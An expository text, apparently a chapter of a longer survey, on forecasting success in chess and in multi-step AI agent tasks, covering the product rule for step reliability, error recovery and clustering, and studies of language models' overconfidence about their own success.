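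Keren attributes the difference to people's calculation errors and time pressure, but some of it may arise because an engine set to 1500 is stronger than a person rated 1500. To play at reduced strength, Stockfish searches less deeply and applies a random bias that can make it prefer a weaker move. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, caution that such errors are unlike human ones and that the engine's settings are not human ratings. In their matches between three settings, the higher ones did better, but the differences did not form a consistent rating scale.

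People may also fail to convert an advantage because the right moves are hard to find. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how likely players are to follow the engine's best line, including the opponent's replies. The chance of finding the best move is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0})$, where $\Delta$ is the centipawn difference between the best and second-best moves and $\Delta_0$ describes how large a difference a player can detect. The chance $P$ of following the whole line is the product of the chances for each move. Barthelemy expresses the difficulty as an entropy, $S=-\log_2 P$, which rises by one bit each time $P$ halves.

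Barthelemy set $\Delta_0$ to 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. If the best move is 50 centipawns better than the next at each of eight turns, four by each side, an expert has a 95% chance of following the line, an intermediate player 8% and a beginner 2%. Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Chess Championship. Over eight turns, the average entropy for beginners stayed between 6 and 7 bits, equivalent to a chance of between 1 in 64 and 1 in 128. For experts it was often below 4 bits, equivalent to a chance better than 1 in 16. Experts had the most trouble in nearly even positions.

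However, all the games were between strong players, not beginners, and the three levels are only settings of $\Delta_0$. The measure also rates a position as hardest when the two best moves are almost equally good, which is when choosing the second-best does the least harm. A player who departs from the engine's line may still win easily. The entropy is therefore a weaker indicator of the chance of winning than blunder potential, which counts only moves that worsen the result.

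### Models of fallible players

Another way to estimate a player's chances is to predict the moves, mistakes included. Regan's model assigns a probability to every legal move. As he explains in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), the version he used from 2011 to 2019 starts from $\delta_i$, the amount by which move $i$ is worse than the best move according to an engine. If the best move has probability $p_1$, the probability of move $i$ is

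$$p_i = p_1^{\,\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)},$$

with $p_1$ chosen so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $s$ describes the player's sensitivity to small differences between moves, and lower is better. The parameter $c$ stands for consistency, and higher values make large mistakes rarer. Fitting both to the games of players at a given rating yields move probabilities for that rating.

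Suppose a player has three possible moves: the best one, one that is 0.2 pawns worse, and one that is 1.8 pawns worse. With $s=0.2$ and $c=0.5$, the model gives them probabilities of 66.7%, 33.3% and 0.03%. For a weaker player with $s=0.8$ and the same $c$, the probabilities are 55.3%, 37.7% and 7.0%. The weaker player finds the best move only slightly less often but makes the 1.8-pawn mistake about 200 times as often.

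In this version, the best move is always the most likely one, which is not true of real players. Regan's later model also uses each move's evaluations at shallower search depths, because he thinks weaker players are more easily "diverted by shiny objects". It gives the highest probability to an inferior move in 10% to 20% of positions, and its predictions are 2 to 3 percentage points better.

Maia, a neural network trained on games from Lichess, predicts human moves without such a formula. In *Gambits*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) describe nine versions for different rating levels. Park mentions successors that also account for the player's skill, including Allie, which predicts thinking time as well.

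Such a model can forecast a game's result by playing both sides from the current position to the end thousands of times, picking each move at random according to its predicted probabilities. In reinforcement learning notation, the average result estimates $V^{\pi}(s)$, where the policy $\pi$ includes the player's mistakes and the environment includes the opponent's. Maharaj and colleagues suggest simulating games with Maia to study gambits, openings in which a player gives up material for an attack. Stockfish scores one of these, the Stafford Gambit, at −2.56 pawns for the player who tries it, but they note that gambits still do well in amateur games, where opponents often miss the refutation.

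A model can predict single moves well and still get the winning chances wrong. Regan gives the example of a weak player with a 5% chance of a losing blunder on each move. If blunders are independent, this player gets through 30 moves without one in 21% of games. A model that estimated the blunder rate at 4% would predict 29%. Simulated results therefore need checking against real ones.

### Fitting an agent's forecasts to its record

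The simpler method, which produced Lichess's formula, is to fit the chance of success to the past results of similar players. A forecaster for AI agents could do the same with past attempts at similar tasks by the same model with the same scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and working loop. For each attempt, it would record a score available before the attempt began, such as the agent's own stated probability of success, and whether the attempt succeeded. It could then fit a curve from the scores to the success rates and test the curve on attempts left out of the fit.

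If the agent had said about 90% before 40 earlier tasks and succeeded in 22 of them, the forecaster would change the agent's next 90% to 55%. This works whether the failures came from slips or from bad plans, because the record includes both. The forecaster doesn't have to show the agent its record; doing so is a separate way of trying to improve forecasts.

Agents have much shorter records than chess players. With 40 attempts, the 55% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Adding attempts by other agents or at other kinds of task would reduce the random error, but the resulting rate might not apply to this agent and task, just as Stockfish's winning chances don't apply to amateurs.

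A curve based only on the agent's stated probability would still give a 5-step and a 50-step task the same forecast if that probability is 90% for both. To tell them apart, the forecaster would have to include the number of steps or some other sign of difficulty, much as Park used ratings and time limits as well as the position. The forecaster would also have to refit the curve whenever the model or scaffold changed. If an update made the agent more reliable, the old curve's forecasts would be too low until there were enough new attempts to refit it.

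## Tasks made of many steps

In the database example, the chance of avoiding every slip was the product of the steps' reliabilities. This product rule assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. With 99% reliability per step, the predicted chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, calls the rule "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

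### The same work in pieces and in chains

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule by giving 19 models the same work in separate pieces and in chains. The tasks involve APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. Each task takes place in one of 13 simulated environments, most of which have a storyline of 20 segments. In a typical segment, a nightly data request fails because an access token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and report it with its reference number. To pass, it must leave the simulated system in the right state and give the right answer in the right fields.

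Agents attempted each segment on its own, and also chains from the start of a storyline to a given segment. They made five attempts at every task. On average, they passed 92.9% of single segments and 74.4% of 20-segment chains. The figure for chains excludes two of the eleven full-length worlds. No model ever passed the 20-segment chain in those two worlds, where the grading checked steps that the instructions did not mention, although a reference solution did pass. Including them lowers the success rate to 60.9%.

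Both figures are well above what the product rule predicts. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments, so the rule predicts a pass rate of $0.949^{20}$, or about 35%, for chains of 20. It passed 72.7% of them, or 88.9% excluding the two worlds where every model failed. For all 19 models together, the rule predicts 41.4% on the nine remaining worlds, 33 points below the observed 74.4%. For chains of only two segments, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%, but Wan and colleagues note that large errors in individual worlds cancelled out.

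They calculated the product separately for each model and world, because averaging first would have exaggerated the gap. Suppose one model passes every segment and another passes 90% of them. Their average is 95%, so the rule predicts a 36% success rate on chains of 20 segments. But the first model passes every chain and the second passes 12%, so the actual average is 56%, even though each segment's outcome is independent of the others.

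Wan and colleagues give two likely reasons for the gap that remains. One is that chains are graded less strictly than single segments. An agent must pass every check on a segment attempted on its own, but in a chain it must pass only the last segment's checks and any earlier checks on which later work depends. There are few such dependencies, so an agent can get an intermediate answer wrong, or skip the segment, and still pass. Half of the successful runs on 20-segment chains used no more than 14 tool calls, fewer than one per segment. A 20-segment chain is therefore a shorter task than its name suggests. At GPT-5.5's rate on single segments, the rule would predict its 72.7% for a chain of about six segments.

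The other reason is that an agent which passes the early segments of a world tends to pass the later ones too. The arithmetic is the same as for the two models above. If an agent passes every segment in half of its runs and 90% of them in the other half, it completes 56% of the chains. With the same average reliability of 95% per segment in every run, it would complete 36%. Wan and colleagues do not estimate how much of the gap comes from each reason. Grading every segment within the chains would help separate them.

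The failures were also concentrated in two of the nine worlds, which accounted for 169 of the 219 failures in 855 runs on 20-segment chains. The success rates in those two worlds were 4.2% and 17.9%. In the other seven, 50 of 665 runs failed, a success rate of over 92%, which is about the same as for single segments. In nearly all the failed runs in the two difficult worlds, the agent brought the system into the right state and then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. These errors may be slips at the very end, but since nearly every model made them in the same place, they may instead come from misunderstanding what the task requires. Either way, a forecast of 41% for every chain would have been much too low in seven worlds and much too high in two.

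### Errors that agents repair

The product rule also doesn't account for agents fixing their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how often they do so in 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake a step later and eventually returned to the airline's site to continue the search. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as recovered if the agent resolved it without outside help.

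Agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on tasks that involved desktop programs and browsers, and from 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. Different models worked on the two sets, so the difference may not be due to the tasks. On the first set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The median recovery took two steps on the first set and three on the second, but the longest took 78.

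These differences matter for forecasts because, in the invented 20-step example, raising the share of repaired slips from 33% to 66% raises the success rate from 60% to 73%. But Duan and colleagues counted misread instructions and unsupported assumptions as errors too, so their recovery rates cover bad plans as well as slips.

Recovering from errors does not fully determine whether an agent completes a task. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. A formula that treats repaired errors as harmless and unrepaired errors as fatal would therefore overestimate success in the first group and underestimate it in the other two. Some of the difference in completion rates may arise because errors are easier to repair on easy tasks.

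Errors also cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs. Annotators had marked every step as right or wrong in most of them. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

When errors cluster, the product rule underestimates how often an agent finishes without a mistake. In the software figures, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If errors were independent at that rate, an agent would complete 28 steps, the average length of these runs, without a mistake 25% of the time. With the observed clustering, it does so 43% of the time, because the same number of errors falls into fewer runs. The remaining runs are worse, however, because one mistake tends to be followed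 by others. The figures pool easy and hard tasks, which probably accounts for some of the clustering.

After the first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software engineering runs but in only 19% of command-line runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. A failing test exposes a program error that the agent has overlooked, while command-line tasks often lack an equally informative check. A forecaster therefore could not apply the recovery rate from one kind of work to the other.

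Agents can fail to act on evidence of an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of these runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs that a timely repair saved, so it can't show how often repairs work.

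### When a single error is enough

In some tasks the product rule's assumptions nearly hold. The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the 20-disk puzzle and required every move to be correct. An agent with a 1% error rate per move would fail after about a hundred moves on average.

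They solved the puzzle by giving each move to separate calls to a language model and letting the answers compete until one was $k$ votes ahead. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote is right with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

With $p=0.99$, a lead of three votes would reduce the error rate per move to about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves. A lead of four votes would raise this to 99%. Multiplying the success rates of the moves is the right way to forecast here, but each rate must be the one after voting has corrected errors, not the rate for a single answer.

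One mistake can also decide the outcome of a chess-like game. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduced XiangqiBench, a set of 119 positions from xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In each position, the side to move can force checkmate, so the minimax value is a certain win. Twelve models each played every position three times against a strong engine. In the main setting, the models saw the current board and a list of legal moves on every turn, and they could try out lines of play on a copy of the board.

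The models chose the engine's preferred first move in 26.1% of these attempts, but won only 13.9% of the games that began this way. They won just 0.8% of the attempts that began with another move, so the right first move was nearly essential but usually not enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, found the engine's move in 45.1% of its attempts and won 22.1% of all its attempts. GPT-5.5 found the move in 42.9% and won 9.0%. Forecasting a win whenever the first move is right would therefore overstate Gemini's success rate about twofold and GPT-5.5's nearly fivefold.

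Success fell steeply as the number of moves needed for checkmate increased. The last column of the table gives the per-move chance of success that would produce each result under the product rule.

| Moves the model needs for checkmate | Average success rate | Implied success per move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.1% | 48% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 49% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 51% |

The product rule fits these averages closely with a chance of about one half on every move, although the success rate seems to differ between moves. Models found the engine's first move only about a quarter of the time. A win rate of 13.9% after that move implies a success rate of about 61% on each later move if four remain, as in the median position. In 106 of the positions, a single slow move can lose the game because the opponent also threatens a forced checkmate.

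Chai and colleagues themselves call the product rule incomplete, because errors are not independent and wins are concentrated in certain positions. If Gemini had a 22.1% chance of winning each attempt in every position, it would win at least one of three attempts in 52.7% of positions and all three in 1.1%. The actual figures were 38.7% and 5.9%. Gemini did better than its average in some positions and worse in others, similar to how the agents in APIFlow-Bench did well in most worlds and badly in two.

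The difference between finding the move and winning the game can't all be attributed to slips, because a model can choose the right first move without having worked out the rest of the win. When models tried out a line of play, they had to supply the opponent's replies themselves, and in 49.3% of comparable cases the engine then played a different reply. The model had to think again, and its next error could as easily come from a bad plan as from poor execution of a good one. Because of a bug, the interface also wrongly indicated to the models that no move ever gave check. This did not affect the rules or the legal moves, but it may have lowered the success rates.

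*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compares planning and acting more directly. It tested four models on puzzles in which software could check whether each action was possible. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a complete plan. When models acted step by step, and one impossible action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. Acting was no harder in principle, because the models could have written a plan first and then carried it out. An agent that judged its chances by its success at writing plans would be badly overconfident about acting. But the agents did not necessarily follow such plans, and they seldom checked the current state before acting, so some of the impossible actions may have come from poorer planning rather than slips in execution.

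Multiplying step reliabilities is the right way to correct a forecast only when errors are independent and any single error makes the task fail. When agents can repair errors or skip steps, or when errors cluster, the resulting estimate can be wrong by tens of percentage points. In APIFlow-Bench, it was far too pessimistic on average. It is safer to correct the forecast using the success rate on whole tasks of similar length and kind, because that rate already includes the effect of repairs.

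### What models expect of combined tasks

Unlike these experiments, *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) asked for a forecast. It tested how well 16 models know their own abilities. Some of the tasks combined two of eight domains, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning. In a fresh conversation, each model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was of answering a combined task correctly.

Wang measures the results by the Compositional Calibration Error, or CCE. For a set of tasks $T$, it is

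$$\text{CCE}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(|\hat p_{\cap}(t)-A_{\cap}(t)|-|\hat p_{a}(t)-A_{a}(t)|\Big).$$

Here $\hat p_{\cap}$ is the model's predicted accuracy on the combined task and $A_{\cap}$ is its actual accuracy, while $\hat p_a$ and $A_a$ are the same quantities for the task's main domain alone. If a model predicts 80% on a combined task and achieves 30%, an error of 50 points, and predicts 70% in the main domain and achieves 60%, an error of 10 points, the task adds 0.40 to the sum. A CCE of 0 means the model predicts its accuracy equally well on combined and single-domain tasks, though both predictions may be poor. A CCE of 0.5 means its errors are 50 points larger on combined tasks, and the highest possible value is 1.

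In a first test with about 25 tasks and 15 models, the CCE ranged from 0.500 to 0.943. In a larger test, with 112 tasks covering every pair of domains, it ranged from 0.434 to 0.758 across all 16 models. At face value, these results mean that every model was much worse at predicting combined tasks than single-domain ones.

The CCE probably makes the problem look larger than it is. Each model seems to have attempted each of the 112 tasks once, so its accuracy on a task would be either 0 or 1, and a model that correctly gives itself a 50% chance would be off by 0.5 every time. Subtracting the error for the main domain removes this effect only if that error contains the same kind of noise. The CCE also ignores whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. Average confidence and accuracy are more informative. In the larger test, every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy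 was below 54%, so each was overconfident by at least 19 points.

Even this does not show that the models failed to multiply their confidence in the separate domains. A model that expected to be right 86% of the time in each of two domains, and multiplied, would state 74% for the combination, but would still be overconfident if it had overrated itself in both. Detecting multiplication would require comparing the stated confidence with the product of the model's own single-domain forecasts, and the CCE does not include this comparison. The tasks were also questions rather than long jobs with many chances to make a mistake.

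Wang also tested whether models would use knowledge of their own weak domains. In tasks with two parts from different domains, models could answer each part themselves, use a tool or pass it on. Without information about their past performance, they went ahead and gave a wrong answer on 60.0% of the parts from their weak domains. The figure was 60.5% when the prompt included their own scores, and 51.4% when it also told them how to act on those scores. The test measured decisions rather than forecasts, but it suggests that models who know how reliable they are on each part don't take this into account unprompted.

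Models adjust their forecasts somewhat for difficulty. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chances on command-line tasks from the description alone. All of them gave lower forecasts on the harder of two benchmarks, but the forecasts fell by less than the success rates did. The amount by which forecasts exceeded success rates grew from 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2 and from 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The comparison does not separate the number of steps from other sources of difficulty, so the models may have been responding to unfamiliar tools or obscure instructions.

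The evidence therefore shows that models partly adjust their forecasts for difficulty, but not that they multiply the reliabilities of individual steps. Researchers could test this directly with chains like those in APIFlow-Bench, by asking a model to forecast its success on each segment alone and then on the whole chain. If GPT-5.5 knew its reliability on single segments and multiplied those rates together, it would forecast about 35% for a chain of 20, which is 38 points below its actual success rate.

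## Coding tasks forecast in advance, with and without a record of failure

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on whether models can predict their own success. The first used 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their probability of solving each problem before starting work on it. The researchers told the models not to solve the problem yet, warned that failing after predicting success would be a costly mistake, and asked for only a percentage. In a separate conversation, each model had one attempt at writing each program.

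Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks. In the Claude family, overconfidence shrank with each step up in the ranking, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, although several of their models had higher AUROCs than most Claude models.

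A shrinking gap is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. A model that forecasts 90% for every problem has a gap of 50 points when it solves 40% of them and 30 points when it solves 60%. BigCodeBench was also one of the four benchmarks used to rank the models by capability, so the higher-ranked models tended to solve more of its problems. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, because a model that always gives the same forecast has an AUROC of 0.5 however capable it becomes.

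Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, the text that some models generate before they answer, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole problem before giving its "advance" forecast. The results are harder to interpret as forecasts of faultless execution, because a model that must reply immediately with a number can't work out a plan first and may be judging how hard the problem looks. The failures are also ambiguous, because a program can fail its tests when the approach is wrong or when the approach is right but an argument is mistyped.

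### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, models received feedback. Each was offered nine programming contracts in a row, again with hidden reasoning off. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned a dollar if the program passed every test and cost a dollar otherwise. All earlier contracts, programs and results stayed in the conversation. The model was told to keep its record in mind and that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

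Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that each model could do half of them. They took 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that none had, and arranged them in all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable contracts. A model that accepted everything would therefore break even on average and see about four failures in its first eight contracts. Only two of the 512 sequences had no unsolvable contract among the first eight. (GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and got slightly adjusted sets.)

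At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. GPT 4.1's average forecast and acceptance rate had hardly changed since the first contract, so its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat but became much more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of its offers. Profits rose substantially for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

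A model can reasonably be cautious about revising its forecasts after a short record. Suppose it begins with evidence equivalent to ten past attempts, eight of them successful. After four more successes and four failures, its total is 12 out of 18, so its forecast should fall from 80% to 67%. If it begins with evidence equivalent to 40 attempts with the same success rate, its forecast should fall only to 75%. A forecast above 50% at the ninth contract therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored its failures. But GPT 4.1's forecasts barely moved, which would make sense only if it had started with very strong evidence, and its forecasts were too high from the start. Models also learned nothing about the contracts they declined, so a more selective model saw fewer of the failures that might have lowered its forecasts further.

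A small change in forecasts can have a large effect on decisions. Suppose a model's forecasts are spread evenly from 70% to 90%, and it accepts any contract with a forecast above 75%. It accepts three quarters of the contracts. If experience lowers every forecast by ten points, the average falls from 80% to 70%, but the model now accepts only a quarter of the contracts.

A model can also raise its profits by being more selective, without getting better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. A model that accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 80% of the unsolvable ones earns 7.5 cents per contract offered. If it becomes stricter and accepts 70% and 30% instead, it earns 20 cents, even if it still ranks the contracts in the same order. The successful models raised their profits mostly in this way, as their AUROCs improved only slightly.

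### Do the models act on their forecasts?

Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' decisions were rational given their forecasts, because stated probabilities would be weak evidence of an agent's expectations if it ignored them when making decisions. They grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far, $w$, and found the probability threshold $p_T(w)$ that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. For every model, these thresholds matched nearly all decisions.

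They then calculated how much each model valued money. At the threshold, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility function $u$ must satisfy

$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1)+\big(1-p_T(w)\big)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

The scale is arbitrary, so Barkan and colleagues set $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$. If the threshold at zero profit is 75%, the equation gives $u(-1)=-3$, so losing a dollar is three times as bad as gaining one is good. An agent indifferent to risk would accept any contract with a better than even chance of success. All the models were averse to risk at every level of profit and preferred more money to less. The researchers conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their forecasts, but not the best ones, because the forecasts were too high.

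The second half of this test is easier to pass than it looks. Rearranging the equation gives

$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p_T(w)}{p_T(w)}\,\big(u(w)-u(w-1)\big),$$

so any thresholds between 0 and 1 produce a utility function that rises with profit. The evidence for rationality is that a threshold matches the decisions, and this too is only informative for selective models. A model that accepts 95% of contracts will match a threshold of zero at least 95% of the time, whatever it forecasts. Models also wrote the forecast and the decision in the same reply, with the forecast first, which may have made them more consistent.

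An agent can have a high threshold without being risk-averse. Suppose it states its chance of success under faultless execution but expects slips to ruin a third of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. When it states 75%, it expects to succeed 50% of the time, so 75% is its break-even point even if it is risk-neutral. The calculation would classify this agent as risk-averse because it treats the stated probabilities as the ones the agent acts on.

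Changing the payments could distinguish the two explanations. If success paid three dollars and failure still cost one, an agent that lowered its stated forecasts to allow for slips would accept contracts at a stated 37.5%, because it would then expect to succeed 25% of the time, the break-even rate. A risk-averse agent that believed its stated forecasts would require 67.5%, if its threshold on the one-dollar contracts was 75% no matter how much profit it had already made.

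### What kind of failure the models saw

If an agent's forecasts leave out its slips, a record of failure should lower them. Several models in the second experiment did lower their forecasts, but most of the failures in their records were probably not slips. All the models had failed the same 193 problems. If ten models each slipped independently on a fifth of their attempts at a problem they knew how to solve, all ten would fail it about once in ten million times. The 193 problems more likely required knowledge the models lacked, or had instructions they all misread. A model that lowered its forecasts after such failures was mostly correcting its view of what it could solve.

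The choice of contracts also removed the problems on which the models differed. A model could have sorted the rest by knowing what language models in general can do, without knowing anything particular to itself. According to Moran and Whiting, that general knowledge is most of what models know about their abilities.

The wording of the question may matter for models like GPT 4.1, whose forecasts hardly changed. The prompt in the first experiment used the word "would" in asking how likely the model was to solve the problem, and the prompt in the second used "could". An agent that took "could" as a question about ability might reasonably ignore a failure it attributed to a slip. But it should not ignore failures on problems it was unable to solve, and it was instructed to learn from them.

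A better test would record the cause of each failure. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this by having the model write a short lesson about the result after each graded task. In one illustrative record, an agent ordering groceries left out the delivery slot, so the date defaulted to the current day, which looks like a slip. In another, a model proving an inequality assumed without justification that the extreme case was symmetric, which is an error in the plan. Sorting such records by cause would let researchers test the effect of each kind of failure separately.

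Zhang and colleagues use the records to correct confidence stated after a task, not before it. Their method finds 50 similar earlier tasks on which the model was about as confident and calculates the share that succeeded. It then shows the model those records, asks for a new estimate and averages that estimate with the past success rate. They tested the method with four models on nine benchmarks, including three with agents that work through many steps. It distinguished successes from failures at least as well as ten-sample self-consistency, which measures agreement among ten answers to the same task, in 23 of 24 comparisons, and it was much better calibrated. When agents abstained on the 10% of tasks with the lowest confidence, the success rate on the rest rose by up to 8.7 points. The results show that a record can correct overconfidence when the method calculates a success rate from it,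 whatever caused the failures. They don't show that models draw the right conclusion from the record unaided, because half of the final estimate is the past success rate itself.

### A new forecast after each tool call

The third experiment tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models as agents on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software projects. The agents could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command or a Python script. After each call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding, and after submitting their work they gave a final estimate. The instructions said that the quality of these estimates mattered more than success at the task. Reasoning was now on for four of the ten models, since agents can't solve such tasks by reasoning alone. The first estimate came after one tool call, so it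 is not quite an advance forecast.

All ten models were overconfident, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT 4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnets' AUROCs rose at first because their confidence increased quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, then fell below their starting levels as confidence slowly increased on the other tasks too. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submission than after the first call.

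Neglecting future slips does not explain this rise. In the earlier example of 20 steps with a 3% chance of a slip at each and no repairs, an agent that ignores future slips forecasts 90% at the start. Its forecast stays at 90% if it also overlooks the slips it has already made, and falls on average if it notices them, so it does not become more overconfident with time in either case.

An agent's confidence would rise during the task if it made a different error, correctly allowing for the slips it may still make but never noticing the ones it has made. Its forecast would begin at 49%, reach 66% after ten steps and end at 90%, because fewer steps would remain in which it expected something to go wrong. The Sonnets were already overconfident at the start, so they don't match this example exactly, but their later behaviour is closer to overlooking past errors than to ignoring future ones. They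 may also simply have treated activity as progress.

More recent work suggests that agents do respond to errors they can see. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks that required finding and handling objects. All eight generally lowered their confidence after an explicit error message, such as when they tried to go somewhere unreachable. But they also misjudged their own steps, which inflated their forecasts. Such an agent could lower its forecast after a failed command and still become overconfident because of errors that produce no message.

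Early estimates are also uninformative in other kinds of work. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through but reached 0.85 at the end. They attribute the low early figure to agents abandoning one line of search for another, which makes confidence in the abandoned line irrelevant to the outcome. Confidence rose 15 points from earlier in the run to the end when the answer was right and fell 6 points when it was wrong, so these agents, unlike the Sonnets, became less confident when they were failing.

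Barkan and colleagues had no human results for comparison, because paying people to do long coding tasks would have been expensive. The nearest comparison is a study by Trent Cash and colleagues, described in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. People and four chatbots predicted how well they would do at answering trivia questions, forecasting football games and Academy Awards, and identifying drawings. Both groups were overconfident beforehand, but only the people corrected themselves afterwards. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified about 14. These tasks are too different from programming to show how well programmers would predict their own success, but they suggest that overconfidence before a task is not unique to AI.

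### Newer forecasts on command-line tasks

The models in the three experiments are now at least a year old. *Blind Spots*, from October 2026, provides newer advance forecasts from three models. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest models with openly available weights. The other two are much smaller, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for command-line work. The tasks include configuring servers, repairing software and processing data. The researchers averaged five forecasts per task and compared the average with the results of up to 32 attempts.

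All three were overconfident, as were the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested on another set of software tasks. The table compares 100 tasks from the TBLite benchmark with 89 harder ones from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The mean forecasts are approximate because they come from adding the rounded gaps to the success rates.

| Model | TBLite: success rate | Mean forecast | Gap | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Mean forecast | Gap |
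|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 86% | 13 points | 62.3% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 77% | 22 points | 31.5% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 80% | 38 points | 21.6% | 63% | 41 points |

Every model's forecasts fell by less than its success rate did on the harder benchmark, which could be because the models ignored their own slips in carrying out plans. Suppose an agent's plans are correct 90% of the time on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones, and that it carries out a correct plan without a slip that ruins the result 80% of the time on easy tasks and 65% on hard ones. Its success rate falls from 72% to 52%, but if it ignores slips, its forecast falls only from 90% to 80%.

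But a forecaster that doesn't consider plans or slips could also forecast 90% and 80%, by halving the true success rate and adding 54 points. Michael and colleagues found that forecasts changed less than the true probability in their age-at-death task, which has no plan to execute. When guesses could be off by up to 20 years, models were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. Making the question hard enough to lower the true probability by ten points added about seven points of overconfidence for ordinary chat models, but less than two for models that reason before answering.

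By the same measure, the command-line forecasts responded well to difficulty, with a ten-point drop in success rate adding only one or two points to the gap between forecast and success rate. With so few tasks, even that increase could be chance. If the difference between forecast and success rate typically varies by 30 points from task to task, chance alone would change the gap by about four points between the benchmarks. All three gaps grew, but the models attempted the same tasks, so the increases are not independent evidence. Most of the overconfidence was already present on the easier benchmark.

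Within a benchmark, the forecasts were much less informative. On TBLite, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Always forecasting each model's overall success rate would have scored 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. Subtracting 38 percentage points from each of Qwen's forecasts would remove its average overconfidence and improve its score to about 0.26, still no better than the constant forecast. The variation in Qwen's forecasts therefore had little relation to its chances on each task. It forecast an 18% chance of success on one task it solved once in 32 attempts, and 88% on another it never solved.

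The repeated attempts also help show how much of the overconfidence could come from ignoring slips. Unless slips ruin nearly every attempt at a task, an agent with a correct plan should succeed at least once in 32 tries. On TBLite, each model's mean forecast lies between its success rate in single attempts and its best-of-32 result, which was 92.0% for GLM-5.2, 84.0% for Tmax-9B and 85.0% for Qwen. The models could therefore be forecasting as if they would execute flawlessly. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen solved only 56.2% of the tasks even once, while its mean forecast was about 63%. Ignoring slips can't easily account for all of this overconfidence, so Qwen must also have overrated its plans or given numbers unrelated to them.

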